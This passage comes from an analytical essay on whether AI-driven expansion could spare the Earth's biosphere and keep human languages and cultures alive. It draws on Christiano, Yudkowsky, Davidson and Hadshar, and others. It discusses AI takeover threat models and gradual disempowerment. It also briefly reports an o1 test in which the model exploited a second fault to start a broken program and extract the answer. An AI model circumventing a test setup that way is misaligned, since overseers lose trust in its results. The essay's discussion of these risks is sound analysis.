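Christiano did not think the separation could be complete. Alice and Bob need to talk to learn from each other, but talking also lets each mislead the other or play on the other's fears. He credited Dai with much of this worry and had no clean answer to it. They might agree early on to rules against manipulation. They might think separately for a long time, but when they met again, each would have to wonder whether the other had turned hostile. The owner with friends has an easier problem if she already trusts them, but she will eventually have to deal with people outside her circle.

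While neither Alice nor Bob knows who will end up more powerful, both have reason to agree to treat each other with respect. But if they talk slowly while their AIs compete quickly, one of them may have won before they reach an agreement, and the winner has less reason to make one. Christiano suggested remedies that he called pretty weird, such as having the two stay ignorant of the result until they had agreed.

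Christiano was also uneasy about what people would do without competition to discipline them. Someone who never thought about her resources, or a community with hopeless habits of reasoning, would normally lose out to others, but under his proposal their AIs would keep them rich. Dai went further and suggested that human deliberation may have got this far only because of competition, with better habits of thought spreading partly by conquest and partly because societies adopted them to avoid being conquered. Dai guessed that people would lose more than half of the future's potential value by deliberating badly. Christiano guessed they would lose 10% to failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to harder ones. He saw little evidence that societies backslide for good, and worried more that people would use AI to make a bad view permanent. These are guesses, and there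 is no record of people deliberating under such conditions to test them against.

Other critics doubt that AIs can stop competition from shaping values for long. One put the chance that competition will go on shaping them indefinitely at more than 30%. A rival that is content with any thriving successor can experiment more freely than an AI that must keep every successor loyal to its owner. If guarding against drift slows the AI's growth, the slowdown lasts for as long as the owner goes on thinking. Christiano's case for taking time is strongest if she can decide within a few decades, or if AIs learn to make faithful successors using few resources.

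## Sparing the Earth

While owners spend thirty years deciding what they want, their AIs could use up much of the Earth. An owner who feared this might let the AIs expand wherever they like but order them to leave the biosphere intact, meaning all the planet's living things and the air, water and soil they depend on. The owner would have to give this order before the AIs expand, because a wrecked biosphere may be impossible to restore, and some people would not accept a restored one as the same.

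A power that has not yet left the planet would have to give up nearly all its resources to spare the Earth, but once it collects most of the Sun's light, the Earth is only a tiny part of what it has.

### The Earth's share of sunlight

The Sun shines equally in all directions. At the Earth's distance *d*, its light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc with an area of π*R*², so its share of the light is (*R*/2*d*)². With *R* = 6.4 million metres and *d* = 150 billion metres, that is about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

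According to Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the Earth intercepts about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, the Sun gives out 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and all the galaxies that people could ever affect give out about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. Anyone who controlled all those galaxies would give up about five parts in 10³⁰ of that output by leaving the Earth its sunlight.

In practice the sacrifice would probably be larger. A power that wanted the Sun's light would surround the Sun with a cloud of collectors, known as a Dyson swarm. If the collectors orbit farther out than the Earth, they miss only the light that the Earth catches. But a swarm at Mercury's distance needs less than a sixth of the collecting area of one at the Earth's distance, and its gap would have to be much wider than the Earth, because the Sun is much wider. For the whole Sun to stay visible from the Earth, the gap would need a radius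 of about 430,000 kilometres and would take up 14 millionths of the swarm's area. It would also have to follow the Earth around its orbit. Leaving a whole belt permanently open instead would take up about 0.7% of the swarm, although other collectors farther out could catch most of the light that came through.

The swarm will also eventually radiate nearly all the energy it collects as infrared. If this radiation spread evenly, the Earth would receive about as much energy from the swarm as it now does from the Sun, and receiving both would make the planet roughly 50°C hotter. A power that wanted to spare the Earth would have to aim its waste heat elsewhere for as long as the swarm existed. Anyone who controlled collectors between the Earth and the Sun could also threaten to block the Earth's sunlight.

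A power might want the Sun's matter as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun* calls the Sun the most nutritious thing reasonably close to us, meaning that it holds a great deal of the mass and energy needed to make computers. Over its life the Sun turns less than a thousandth of its mass into light. A power that could use the rest would have to either leave the Sun alone for the Earth's sake or replace sunlight with an artificial lamp. A lamp that matched the Earth's present sunlight for five billion years would fuse about 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of hydrogen, less than a thousandth of the mass of the Moon. Something would still have to hold the Earth in a suitable orbit. So even this power could keep the planet's plants alive with a tiny share of the Sun's mass, if the people who cared about the Earth accepted a lamp in place of the Sun.

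### How much industry a living planet can hold

These figures apply only once there is industry in space. The sunlight reaching the Earth is about 10,000 times the 20 terawatts (trillion watts) that people now use. A group that has to keep the planet livable must use far less than that.

Heat is one limit on how much energy people can use on Earth. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, and fuel such as uranium or hydrogen adds heat the planet would not otherwise have. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back to space. The energy a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so to radiate 1% more, its temperature must rise by 0.25%. For the Earth, that is about 0.7°C, and feedbacks such as extra water vapour in the air would add to it. Industry would release 1,200 terawatts of heat, 1% of the sunlight the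 Earth absorbs, if it used 60 times as much energy as today.

Solar panels avoid most of this problem, because they use light that would have warmed the ground anyway, but they take up land. The Earth's surface receives an average of about 190 watts of sunlight per square metre. If panels covered a tenth of all land, an area almost as large as Russia, and turned a fifth of that sunlight into electricity, they would produce about 570 terawatts, or 28 times present use. Farms already cover a third of the land, so it would be hard to find another tenth without clearing forests or covering deserts, which also have wildlife.

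At ordinary growth rates these limits are far off. The physicist Tom Murphy noted that American energy use had grown by an average of 2.9% a year over some 350 years, though more slowly since about 1980. Vinding explains in *The future of growth* that Murphy then assumed a rate of 2.3%, which conveniently multiplies energy use by ten every century. At that rate people would release the 1,200 terawatts in about 180 years, and would need panels on all land in less than 250. Some economists reply that economic growth need not depend on growth in energy use. Murphy answered, in an account published by UC San Diego, that even life in a virtual world needs physical resources to build and run the computers.

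Materials seem less likely to set the limit. The 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* predicted that demand for resources would outrun supply. Palladium's *The Limits to Growth Are Interplanetary* points out that oil and coal production have risen since then, partly because people kept finding new deposits. Mining can still destroy a lot of habitat long before the ore runs out.

AI could bring the limits much closer. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note they describe as rough, argue that once machines can do all physical work, factories full of robots will build more such factories. AI would begin by directing human workers, which might raise output about tenfold. Robots would then take over, and their number might at first double about once a year. Davidson and Hadshar estimate this rate in two ways. American manufacturers own physical capital worth about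 twice the value they add each year, so factories that made only more factories would double in two years, or perhaps one if AIs ran them better. A $100,000 robot that did $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months, but the cost of building new factories quickly raises this estimate to about a year too. They also allow that the first doublings might take a few years.

They expect growth to speed up after that, because practice makes robots cheaper to build. They estimate that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so it seems physically possible for the number of robots to double in days or weeks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* is more doubtful. It predicts that AI will sharply accelerate technology, but its growth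 forecasts differ from those of the explosive-growth theorists "by orders of magnitude".

Davidson and Hadshar also think that energy, more than raw materials, will limit how many robots Earth can support, since the human body shows that a capable machine can be made mostly of carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. They calculated that 5% of the planet's sunlight could run 100 trillion humanoid robots, or about 12,000 for each living person. Solar panels with 20% efficiency would have to cover at least a quarter of the planet to supply this, an area almost as large as all its land. A planet that kept its forests and farms could therefore support far fewer robots.

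Suppose that all industry doubles once a year at first, and that its growth rate doubles after every three doublings, which is about the middle of their range. Energy use would reach 60 times today's level after four and a half years. Only fourteen months later it would reach 10,000 times today's level, equal to all the sunlight that falls on the Earth. The table compares powers that stop early with a rival that grows to that level. The lag is how much longer each power would need to catch up at a steady pace if it dropped its rule.

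| Rule that the power follows on Earth | Energy it can use | Rival's advantage | Lag if industry doubles every year | Lag if it doubles every three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth in energy use | 20 terawatts | 10,000 to 1 | 13 years | 40 days |
| Solar panels on a tenth of the land | 570 terawatts | 350 to 1 | 8.5 years | 25 days |
| Waste heat that warms the planet by 0.7°C | 1,200 terawatts | 170 to 1 | 7.4 years | 22 days |

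Faster doubling shortens the lag but does not reduce the rival's advantage. A power whose industry doubles every three days would need only three weeks to catch up from the position in the last row, but for those three weeks it would face a rival with 170 times as much energy.

A power that spares the Earth could escape the limits by growing in space, and its 1,200 terawatts is plenty for that. Lifting a kilogram out of the Earth's gravity takes at least 63 million joules. Even if launchers wasted nine-tenths of their energy, 1% of that supply could send up about 1.6 million tonnes a day. Factories in space could then double without warming anything alive, but the power may not survive long enough for them to outgrow its rival's industry.

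### Losing a year

A power that delays its expansion can lose the galaxies that pass out of reach in the meantime, and can also fall behind any rival that did not wait.

Waiting loses only a tiny share of the reachable galaxies. Ord calculated that about three of some 20 billion pass beyond reach each year, or about one part in five billion. Sandberg's figures give the same fraction, though Ord counts more galaxies. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of them, and a delay of a hundred million years about 2%. Like Sandberg, Ord thought that a tiny gain in speed would justify a year's wait, as would a tiny gain in the chance of success or in the quality of what a civilisation went on to build. The proportions hardly change for slower ships, down to about 2% of the speed of light.

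Christiano's estimate of the delay is also short. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI by something "more like a month than a year", though he stressed that this depended on how events unfolded. The table suggests that he was assuming fast industrial growth. If industry doubles every three days, keeping the planet's warming to 0.7°C delays a power by about three weeks. If it doubles as slowly as a population of rats, the delay is about ten months, and if it doubles once a year, more than seven years. Even then, the power would lose only about one and a half billionths of the galaxies within reach.

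The loss relative to a rival is much larger. If both sides' industries double every year and one side starts a year late, it is half the rival's size. If they double every month, a year's delay makes it 1/4,096 of the rival's size. Accelerating growth widens the gap, because the leader reaches each faster stage first. In the example above, a rival with a year's head start is twice as large after three years, four times as large after four and a half years, and 45 times as large shortly before it reaches the planet's limit.

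Once the rival can grow no further, the gap closes, because the late starter reaches the same ceiling a year later. Growing more slowly for ever would reduce a side's share towards nothing, but starting late does not, as long as growth stops somewhere and each side has its own resources to grow into. Two powers that each securely owned half of the solar system would end up equal no matter which began growing first. The late one would lose one year's use of its half, out of billions of years.

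So the lost year matters if the rival can use its lead before the lead disappears. The rival could attack. Davidson and Hadshar warn that a nation ahead in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage, and a 45-to-1 gap in industrial output would be larger than the gap between most countries that have fought wars. The rival could also claim resources that nobody owns yet. If two powers grow at the same rate into unclaimed territory until none remains, they divide it in proportion to their sizes. A power half as large as its rival gets a third, and one at a 170-to-1 disadvantage gets about 0.6%. Even after such a division, sunlight would be hard to share, because collectors close to the Sun shade those behind them.

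Sparing the Earth therefore has a low expansion tax for a power with no serious rival, or with rivals that respect its property. A power in an open race could lose almost everything by doing so. The limits handicap it only because its rival ignores them, so an agreement that bound both sides would remove most of the disadvantage.

### Would a power with other goals pay?

A human owner who loves the Earth has a reason to give up the resources needed to spare it. A superintelligent AI with goals of its own might not, however few resources that took. Yudkowsky argued this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2024. He was answering those advocates of building AI as fast as possible who say that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so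 large. He pointed out that the same 4.5 parts in ten billion of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and nobody expects Arnault to send them $77 merely because he can afford it. In Yudkowsky's view, whether Arnault wants to spend the money matters far more than the size of his fortune.

Yudkowsky also rejected the hope that people could buy their sunlight through trade. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. But this assumes that both countries continue to exist. Comparative advantage did not save horses when cars arrived, because a horse's work was no longer always worth the hay it ate. People could pay for their sunlight only by using it to make something that an AI valued more than whatever the AI itself could make with the same light.

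His argument needs at least one AI that wants all the sunlight, and he gave several reasons to expect one. Companies earn more from AIs that work hard at difficult problems, so if one company settled for an easygoing AI, another would build a more driven one. A chess program such as Stockfish fights for every pawn because it searches for winning moves, without any feeling about pawns. A lazy AI might even build an energetic one to do its work. As evidence he cited a test of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model had to break into a program, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model found another fault, used it to start the program itself, and had the program hand over the answer.

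That episode shows that training on hard problems can make an AI persist at a task, but not that the model wanted unlimited resources. An AI could persist at any task it was given and still have no use for a whole star. The point about competing companies is stronger, because even if most AIs showed restraint, that would not protect the Earth from one that showed none.

Some commenters on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* objected to the comparison with Arnault. One noted that he has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77, so it would have been right to predict that someone that rich would spare something for the less fortunate. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that billionaires choose which causes they give to, and an AI might not choose humanity. Another commenter thought it mattered that people would be asking to keep what they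 already have, which seems easier to grant than a random request. This argument would persuade someone who already believed that taking things is wrong, so it assumes part of what is in dispute.

A different reply appeals to the AI's own interests. One commenter suggested that a superintelligence might one day meet others elsewhere in the universe that would judge how far to trust it by how it had treated its makers. Sparing people would take few resources and could make it look trustworthy. He compared the Earth to an inherited work of art that costs a dollar a year to store and might someday find a buyer. The answer was that humans can't negotiate with such an AI any more than rocks can, so other AIs might see nothing wrong in destroying humans. The commenter's reason is weak because nobody knows what those other AIs would admire, but it might be enough when sparing people would take so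 little.

Christiano replied that an AI might care slightly about people for their own sake. Under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions closer to 50% than 99%. Yudkowsky had said he was refuting only the bad argument that the size of the solar system would by itself keep people safe. The two therefore roughly agree about how much an AI would give up by sparing people, but disagree about whether it would want to spare them at all.

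An AI that cared slightly about people might still not save the biosphere. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that such an AI could boil the oceans while keeping people alive in shelters, and that preserving the Earth would take more resources than either shelters or scans of people's brains. The sunlight falling on the Earth is about 250,000 times the 800 gigawatts that human bodies need. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay distinguished caring a little from caring enough. If an economy is taking the planet apart, air and food become expensive manufactured goods, and an AI that would pay only a dollar for someone's survival will not buy them.

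Anyone who wanted an AI to spare the Earth would therefore have to make it care about the Earth as well as the people on it. A faint concern would be enough for an AI without rivals, because sparing the Earth would mean giving up only a few parts in ten billion of its resources. In an open race, the AI would have to accept its rival's 170-to-1 advantage or trust that nobody would exploit it, and a faint concern would hardly make it do so.

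### Things that nobody can make

Most people care about nature to some degree, and economists have studied how that concern changes as people get richer. John Krutilla, an American economist, set out the basic argument in *Conservation Reconsidered* in 1967. He observed that technology keeps making manufactured goods cheaper but cannot make another Grand Canyon or bring back an extinct species. As people get richer they have more manufactured goods but no more wild places, so each remaining wild place becomes more valuable compared with everything else. Development is also often irreversible, so a society that dams a canyon may never get it back, while one that waits can still build the dam later. Krutilla added that some people value a wild place they never mean to visit, because they are glad that it exists.

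*Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay* (2023) combined 396 studies of what people said they would pay for ecosystem services, the benefits nature provides, such as forests to walk in. It found an income elasticity of about 0.6, meaning that when income rises by 10%, the amount people would pay rises by about 6%. Ecosystem services are stagnating or declining while the economy grows, so their value rises by about 1.7% a year relative to other goods, a rate that would double it in about 41 years. The study concluded that the World Bank should raise its estimate of the value of forest services by around 40% to account for this rise.

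The same rise affects anyone who plans to use up nature now and compensate people later. Suppose the damage is worth 1 unit in the first year. If the yearly compensation stays fixed, a fund of 20 units growing at 5% a year could cover it forever. If the compensation rises by 1.7% a year, the fund must start with about 30 units, or 1.5 times as much. The ratio is larger under very fast growth. If the economy and the fund both grew by 50% a year and nature stayed the same, an elasticity of 0.6 would raise the compensation by 30% a year. The fund would then need 5 units, or 2.5 times the 2 units needed for fixed compensation.

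It matters that the elasticity is below 1, because at 1 or above the bill would rise at least as fast as wealth, and no fund could ever cover it. At 0.6, people would spend more on nature as they got richer, but a smaller share of their income. If people would now give 1% of their income to protect the biosphere, and that income grew about two billion times, as it might if they came to own all the Sun's light, they would give about two millionths of it. That is still some 4,000 times the share of sunlight that the Earth takes, so they could easily pay to spare the Earth even while giving a smaller share of their income.

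This extrapolates far beyond the evidence. The surveys record what people with today's incomes say they would pay, which may differ from what they would do, and nobody can check an elasticity against incomes a billion times higher. The evidence also comes from human beings. An AI that had never valued a forest would not come to value one by getting richer, and Krutilla's argument would give it no reason to leave one standing. Surveys of this kind usually cover a particular forest or lake, not what people would give up to keep the whole biosphere while a rival was outgrowing them. A power would face that choice in the few years when sparing the Earth would set it back most.

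## Keeping a language or culture in use

A forest usually survives if people leave it alone, but a language stays in use only while people speak it. Someone who wants Welsh to stay in use therefore depends on other people choosing to speak it, generation after generation. The same is true of most parts of a culture, including its festivals, manners, crafts and worship.

People can store part of a language or culture in very little space. The Hebrew Bible has about 1.2 million letters, or a few megabytes, so Shulman's probes could carry a whole library of texts, grammars and recordings without a noticeable delay. A large AI model is another kind of store. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) discusses a proposal by Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans that such models work more like markets or the printing press than like intelligent agents. They summarise and rearrange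 what people have produced, and lose some of the detail. Any archive also lacks whatever nobody thought to write down, such as how children tease each other or which remarks count as rude. People pass those things on by doing them together, so if everyone stops for a lifetime, nobody is left who can teach them.

Two people who love the same language may want different things. One would be content if people spoke Welsh again after a gap, and can wait as long as records of the language survive. The other wants parents to keep passing it on to their children without a break, and no later spending can undo a break.

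### Hebrew after fifteen centuries

Hebrew is the best evidence that people can revive a language centuries after it has lost its native speakers. People stopped speaking it as a mother tongue in about the fourth or fifth century AD, but Jews went on praying in it, and rabbis, scholars and poets went on writing in it. Late in the nineteenth century Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, the first to propose reviving it, campaigned for Jews to speak it every day, began a major dictionary and raised his own children in Hebrew. His daughter Dola (1902–2004) was one of the first native speakers of modern times. Jewish migrants to Ottoman Palestine then brought the language into daily use in their settlements. Estimates from the 2010s put the number of speakers at between 9 and 11 million, more than half of them native.

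Linguists disagree about how far modern Hebrew is the same language as ancient Hebrew. Ghil'ad Zuckermann calls it "Israeli" and regards it as a hybrid to which Yiddish, the mother tongue of many of the revivers, contributed as much as Hebrew did. Others regard it as a Semitic language heavily influenced by European languages. Most speakers no longer use some of the old sounds. For example, the Hebrew word for "Hebrew" once began with a consonant made deep in the throat, but most Israelis now begin it with a vowel. Medieval writers had already changed the language's grammar and borrowed words from Aramaic and Greek while it had no native speakers.

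The revival of Hebrew also displaced other languages. In the twentieth century about 10,000 people, mostly from old Jewish communities in the region, spoke a local variety of Judeo-Arabic. Their descendants took up Hebrew, and only a handful of speakers remain. Hebrew's revival was therefore a loss for anyone who valued the speech of those particular families.

Hebrew was also an unusually favourable case. People went on reading and praying in it for all those centuries, so it never depended on an archive alone. The settlers came from many countries and needed a common language. A language that survives only in a missionary's word list has neither advantage, so Zuckermann's attempt to apply the lessons of Hebrew to Aboriginal languages in Australia is a much harder test. A patient principal who owned a galaxy could afford a perfect archive of Welsh and any number of teachers, but would still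 need to find people who wanted to learn it.

### What Welsh costs

The Welsh Government wants a million people to speak Welsh by 2050. Its strategy for reaching that goal has a budget of £56.5 million for 2026-27, according to its *Evidence paper on Draft Budget 2026-27* (2025). The money pays for adult lessons, Welsh-speaking nursery groups, community newspapers and the Eisteddfod (a yearly festival of poetry and music), and includes £80,000 to support Welsh teaching in Patagonia. A separate education budget provides another £8.7 million to train and keep teachers who can work in Welsh. Nobody knows the total, because the health, housing and childcare departments also spend money on the language and the government cannot separate out that spending.

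The finance minister, Drakeford (2025), in *Written Statement*, put the whole Welsh budget at over £27 billion, so the identifiable spending is about 0.2% of it. This is a very low expansion tax. A holder who gave up 0.2% of income for ever would still have 97% as much wealth as a pure saver when the saver's wealth had grown a millionfold. Alternatively, a one-time fund of £1.1 billion, growing at 5% a year, would pay a fixed bill of £56.5 million every year. But most of the money pays people, so the bill will probably rise with wages. If it rose by 3% a year, the fund would need £2.8 billion. These figures leave out the hours that learners spend, which do not appear in any budget.

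The results are harder to measure than the costs. The Welsh Government's *Welsh language data from the Annual Population Survey* compares two sources. The census counted 582,400 speakers in 2001, 562,000 in 2011 and 538,300 in 2021. The household survey found 731,000 in the year to March 2010 and 843,700 in the year to March 2026. Statisticians have not fully explained the gap. The census is a compulsory form that people fill in themselves, while an interviewer asks the survey questions, and people seem more likely to say they speak Welsh over the telephone. Falling sample sizes have also made the survey less reliable. The government measures its target by the census, so the number of speakers must rise by 86% by 2050 to meet it, after falling by 8% between 2001 and 2021. The number might have fallen faster without the money, but there is no comparable case to test this against.

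In the survey, 27.3% of people could speak Welsh but only 14.5% spoke it every day. Almost half of children aged 3 to 15 could speak it, many of them presumably because they learn it at school, though that share has gradually fallen since 2019. Children who learn Welsh at school still need neighbours to speak it with, and the share of people who can speak it ranges from 77% in Gwynedd, in the north-west, to 12% in Blaenau Gwent, in the south-east.

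The pattern by age is more hopeful in New Zealand. Figure.NZ's *People in New Zealand who can speak Te Reo Māori* reports that in 2023, 10% of people aged 15 to 24 could hold an everyday conversation in Māori at least fairly well, compared with 2% of people over 75. This may be partly because Māori make up more of the young population. But since the 1980s New Zealand has also had "language nests", nursery schools where fluent adults, often grandparents, speak only Māori to small children. This method needs fluent elders, so a government that put it off for forty years would save some money but would have to start from recordings instead.

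### If machines make most of the culture

Lessons and festivals help only if people still decide which habits to take up. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose that ability little by little, without any AI system seizing control. In their account, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they cannot run without them. People make a culture, choose which parts to keep and teach it to their children, so a custom that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. The Shakers, an American sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost none today. If AI systems wrote most of the sermons, songs and arguments, a creed like that could keep spreading even if few people were left to follow it.

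This protection was always weak. It removed customs that stopped people from living and working, but slavery and foot-binding lasted for centuries. Losing it would matter most for ideas that cripple or wipe out their human followers. The loss would not affect harmless minority languages, which were already dying out under the old conditions.

AI could begin to change a culture well before it produces cultural work on its own. *Who's in Charge* (2026) expects people to compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants. If such teams work faster than people alone, and if relying on the assistant shifts the values in what they produce, culturally important work will drift away from what people value without anyone having chosen this. *Memetic Capture* (2026) adds that people may not notice. People know when they lose a job, but culture forms the tastes by which they judge culture, so a gradual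 change feels like wanting something new. On this view, boycotts and elections are poor defences because they depend on people feeling the loss.

A grandchild who never learned Welsh seldom misses it, but later generations can still notice the loss of a language. Ben-Yehuda felt the absence of spoken Hebrew some fifteen centuries after it stopped being an everyday language, and the Welsh can see from a census how many speakers they have lost. A change in values is harder to measure, so there is more reason to worry that it will go unnoticed.

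In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the estimates of robot growth, argued that AI systems may supply most culture, but people will decide what sells if they still own most of the wealth. People exploited by AI content will visibly do badly and lose status, while those who choose better will prosper and be copied. He also thought the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* depended on AI systems serving their owners poorly. If they serve their owners well, he expected power to concentrate among a few people. He guessed that the disempowerment of everyone was about a tenth as likely as either that outcome or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. One reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* had already made a similar point about concentration of power.

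One reply to the first objection is that buyers' wishes come largely from culture, so whoever makes most of the culture helps shape those wishes. People with almost no money already run anonymous accounts that sway political talk among the very rich. Davidson answered that people will own the AIs that make the culture. That may not help much if the owners are shareholders in a company that competes for clicks. Another participant gave the example of the court of Louis XVI, which read Voltaire despite his politics because few writers were as witty. AI would make wit plentiful, so even if people friendly to human interests paid for only 1% of the content, it could be about as engaging as the rest, and readers who preferred it would find it.

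*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) raises a different objection to all of these scenarios. They assume that AI keeps improving while human institutions slowly decay, but the chip factories and power grids AI needs depend on working institutions. If institutions decayed enough for people to lose their culture, AI might also stop improving, unless AI systems had taken over the institutions by then.

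These objections offer more to human beings in general than to people who hold a small culture. Many Welsh families came to bring up their children in English by copying people who prospered. If a few people held most of the power, the future of Welsh would depend on whether they cared about it. But AI might also remove some of the pressure on small languages. Their speakers learn large languages mainly for work, and they would have less reason to do so if machines translated well or wages disappeared. Contact with machines can also enrich a human practice. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* cites research finding that human players of the board game Go made better and more original moves after an AI program played a famous and unexpected move in a 2016 match. But those players still wanted to play Go, and a machine cannot help a language in the same way if nobody wants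 to speak it.

### Groups that grow by keeping apart

Some cultures gain new speakers easily because their members have many children and most of the children stay. The Amish, a North American Christian people who travel by horse and buggy and limit their use of modern technology, mostly speak a German dialect at home. They keep it in use without public funding of the kind Welsh receives. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates their number at 421,200, spread over 33 American states and three Canadian provinces. Holmes gives older figures in *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000*.

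| Period | Amish at the start | Amish at the end | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–2000 | 5,000 | 177,910 | 19 years |
| 2000–2017 | 177,910 | 318,390 | 20 years |
| 2017–2026 | 318,390 | 421,200 | 22 years |
| 2025–2026 | 410,955 | 421,200 | 28 years |

The first figure is rough, and *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* dates the 5,000 to 1920 instead, which would make the early growth even faster. A single year's estimate also doesn't establish a trend, but the usual statement that the Amish double every 20 years may now slightly overstate their growth. *How Do I Count Thee* checked that statement against the number of settlements, households, church districts and ordained men, and most of those had doubling times within a few years of 20.

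Elizabethtown College attributes the growth of the Amish population to families that average five or more children and a retention rate of at least 85%, the share of Amish children who join the church as young adults. If 85% of five children join, 4.25 members replace two parents, so each generation is roughly twice as large as the last, ignoring those who die young or never marry. With families of the same size, growth would stop if only two in five children joined.

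Hanson, who argued in 2009 that fast-growing groups would outgrow everyone else, later built a forecast on this pattern. In *The Insular Fertile Future* he estimated that a population that halved every two generations would take about 1,600 years to die out. He thought it more likely that groups both fertile and insular enough to keep their young from leaving would grow and prevent this. He was not sure then that even the Amish or the Mormons kept enough of their young to keep growing for long, a doubt that the retention figures largely resolve for the Amish. In *Bow To Our Future Overlords* he later expected one or more Amish-like cultures to take over the world by outbreeding everyone else, and advised people who want to influence that world to win such groups' consent. *Cultural Rationality* names the Haredim, strictly observant Orthodox Jews, as another likely winner within a few centuries.

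The arithmetic fits his timescale. If the Amish went on doubling every 20 years, they would equal the world's present population in about 285 years, or in about 400 at last year's slower rate. Several things could stop them long before then. Farming communities need land, and Elizabethtown College says Amish families already move and found new settlements partly to find reasonably priced farmland and non-farm work. Three hundred million Amish could not all live as farmers in small rural districts. Many would have to live in cities, among people whose habits they avoid, and their birth rate or the share of their children who stay Amish would probably fall. They are also pacifists who rely on other people to defend the state they live in.

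A Welsh-language nursery costs money that could have gone into growth, but an Amish family that has five children and keeps them in the church is acting on its values and also increasing the number of people who hold them. Even rules that limit what a family can earn may help the group grow. Doing without a car, for example, keeps work, friends and marriage partners close to home, which probably makes young people less likely to leave. The expansion tax on such a culture is negative as long as the group's influence depends on how many members it has.

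The advantage comes from large families and separation, and the rest of the culture is passed on with them. If city life forced a choice, selection would favour a branch that dropped the dialect but kept having large families over one that kept the dialect but had fewer children. Hanson hoped that groups within the wider society might keep most of its culture while experimenting with marriage and parenthood until some of them had more children. He admitted that this would take more tolerance than he saw around him, and that he knew of no good solution.

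### When growth no longer depends on births

*The Insular Fertile Future* acknowledges that much could change first, and cites Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, about an economy run by uploads. Uploads, like AI systems, can multiply without anyone raising a child. The Amish population takes 20 years to double. Davidson and Hadshar thought robot factories might at first double every year, and an industry that kept up that rate for 20 years would grow about a million-fold.

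In such an economy the rules that keep the Amish together would slow them down. The arrangement Carlsmith describes, in which people's AI assistants earn and bargain for them, would not suit a community that avoids computers unless it let outsiders manage its investments. Rivals could outbid Amish farmers for land, and large families would only mean smaller farms. Much like Welsh speakers, the Amish would then have a way of life that takes few resources to keep up but depends on richer neighbours leaving it alone. Their separation would still be an advantage if AI-made culture does pull people away from what they value, because a community without screens would be among the last it reached.

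The result could be different if governments divided the income from machines equally among people. Birth rates would then matter again, as Trammell and Patel expected wherever a state permanently capped inequality. A group that doubled every generation would receive a growing share of the payments and, in a democracy, of the votes. The Amish way of life would again pay for itself, as long as everyone else kept agreeing to equal shares.

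## Places and objects that no payment replaces

In 1868 the Sioux, a group of Native peoples of the northern Great Plains, had just fought the United States Army to keep settlers off their land. In the Treaty of Fort Laramie, signed that year, the United States set aside a large reservation for their "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation". It included the Black Hills, a forested mountain range in what is now South Dakota that the Sioux regard as holy. No sale of any part of the reservation would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed.

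The promise lasted less than ten years. According to a 1980 U.S. Supreme Court judgment, an army expedition led by George Custer found gold in the hills in 1874, and prospectors rushed in. The government offered to buy the hills for $6 million or rent them for $400,000 a year, but Sioux leaders refused to sell for less than $70 million. In November 1875 President Grant secretly decided that the army should stop keeping miners out. The next summer, seven weeks after Custer's defeat at the Little Bighorn, Congress voted to stop feeding the Sioux unless they gave up the hills. The army took the horses and weapons of those who surrendered, so they had only government rations to live on. Only a tenth of the men signed the deal, but Congress made it law in 1877.

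The Sioux spent most of the next century trying to win compensation. In 1975 the Court of Claims wrote that "a more ripe and rank case of dishonorable dealings" would probably never be found in American history. Five years later the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million, the market value of the hills in 1877, plus 5% annual interest since then. The total was a little over $100 million, and the Sioux refused it.

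The money has stayed in a government trust, and the government has never published the balance. Nauman, a reporter for the Native news outlet Buffalo's Fire, mentions speculation that it exceeds $1 billion. Jace Weaver, in his introduction to an abridged text of the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, puts it at more than $2 billion. Both figures are plausible because the award would have reached $1 billion by 2025 if it had grown by about 5% a year, and $2 billion if it had grown by about 7%.

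When a CNN reporter asked the government for the balance of the award, the Oglala, one of the Sioux tribes, objected. Their president, Frank Star Comes Out, called the request an underhand way of getting them to accept the award and said they would never sell the Black Hills for money. In June 2026 all nine tribal nations in South Dakota voted to develop legislation that would return federal land in the hills (Perez, 2026, *Tribal Nations in South Dakota push forward Black Hills proposal*). Supporters say a return would help protect the region from mining and water pollution (Rooney, 2026, *Tribes working to get Black Hills land returned*).

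### What the unspent money shows

The fund has grown at least tenfold, if the lower estimate is right, but the Sioux are no nearer to having the hills. Money can help where somebody is willing to sell, and Sioux tribes have bought 1,900 acres of the disputed 6,000 square miles, about 0.05% of the area. But most of the land they want back belongs to the federal government, which has offered them compensation instead. Money therefore cannot replace the hills, though the wish to have them back can wait to some extent. Returning the hills in 2100 would satisfy the Sioux alive then, but not the five or six generations who died without them.

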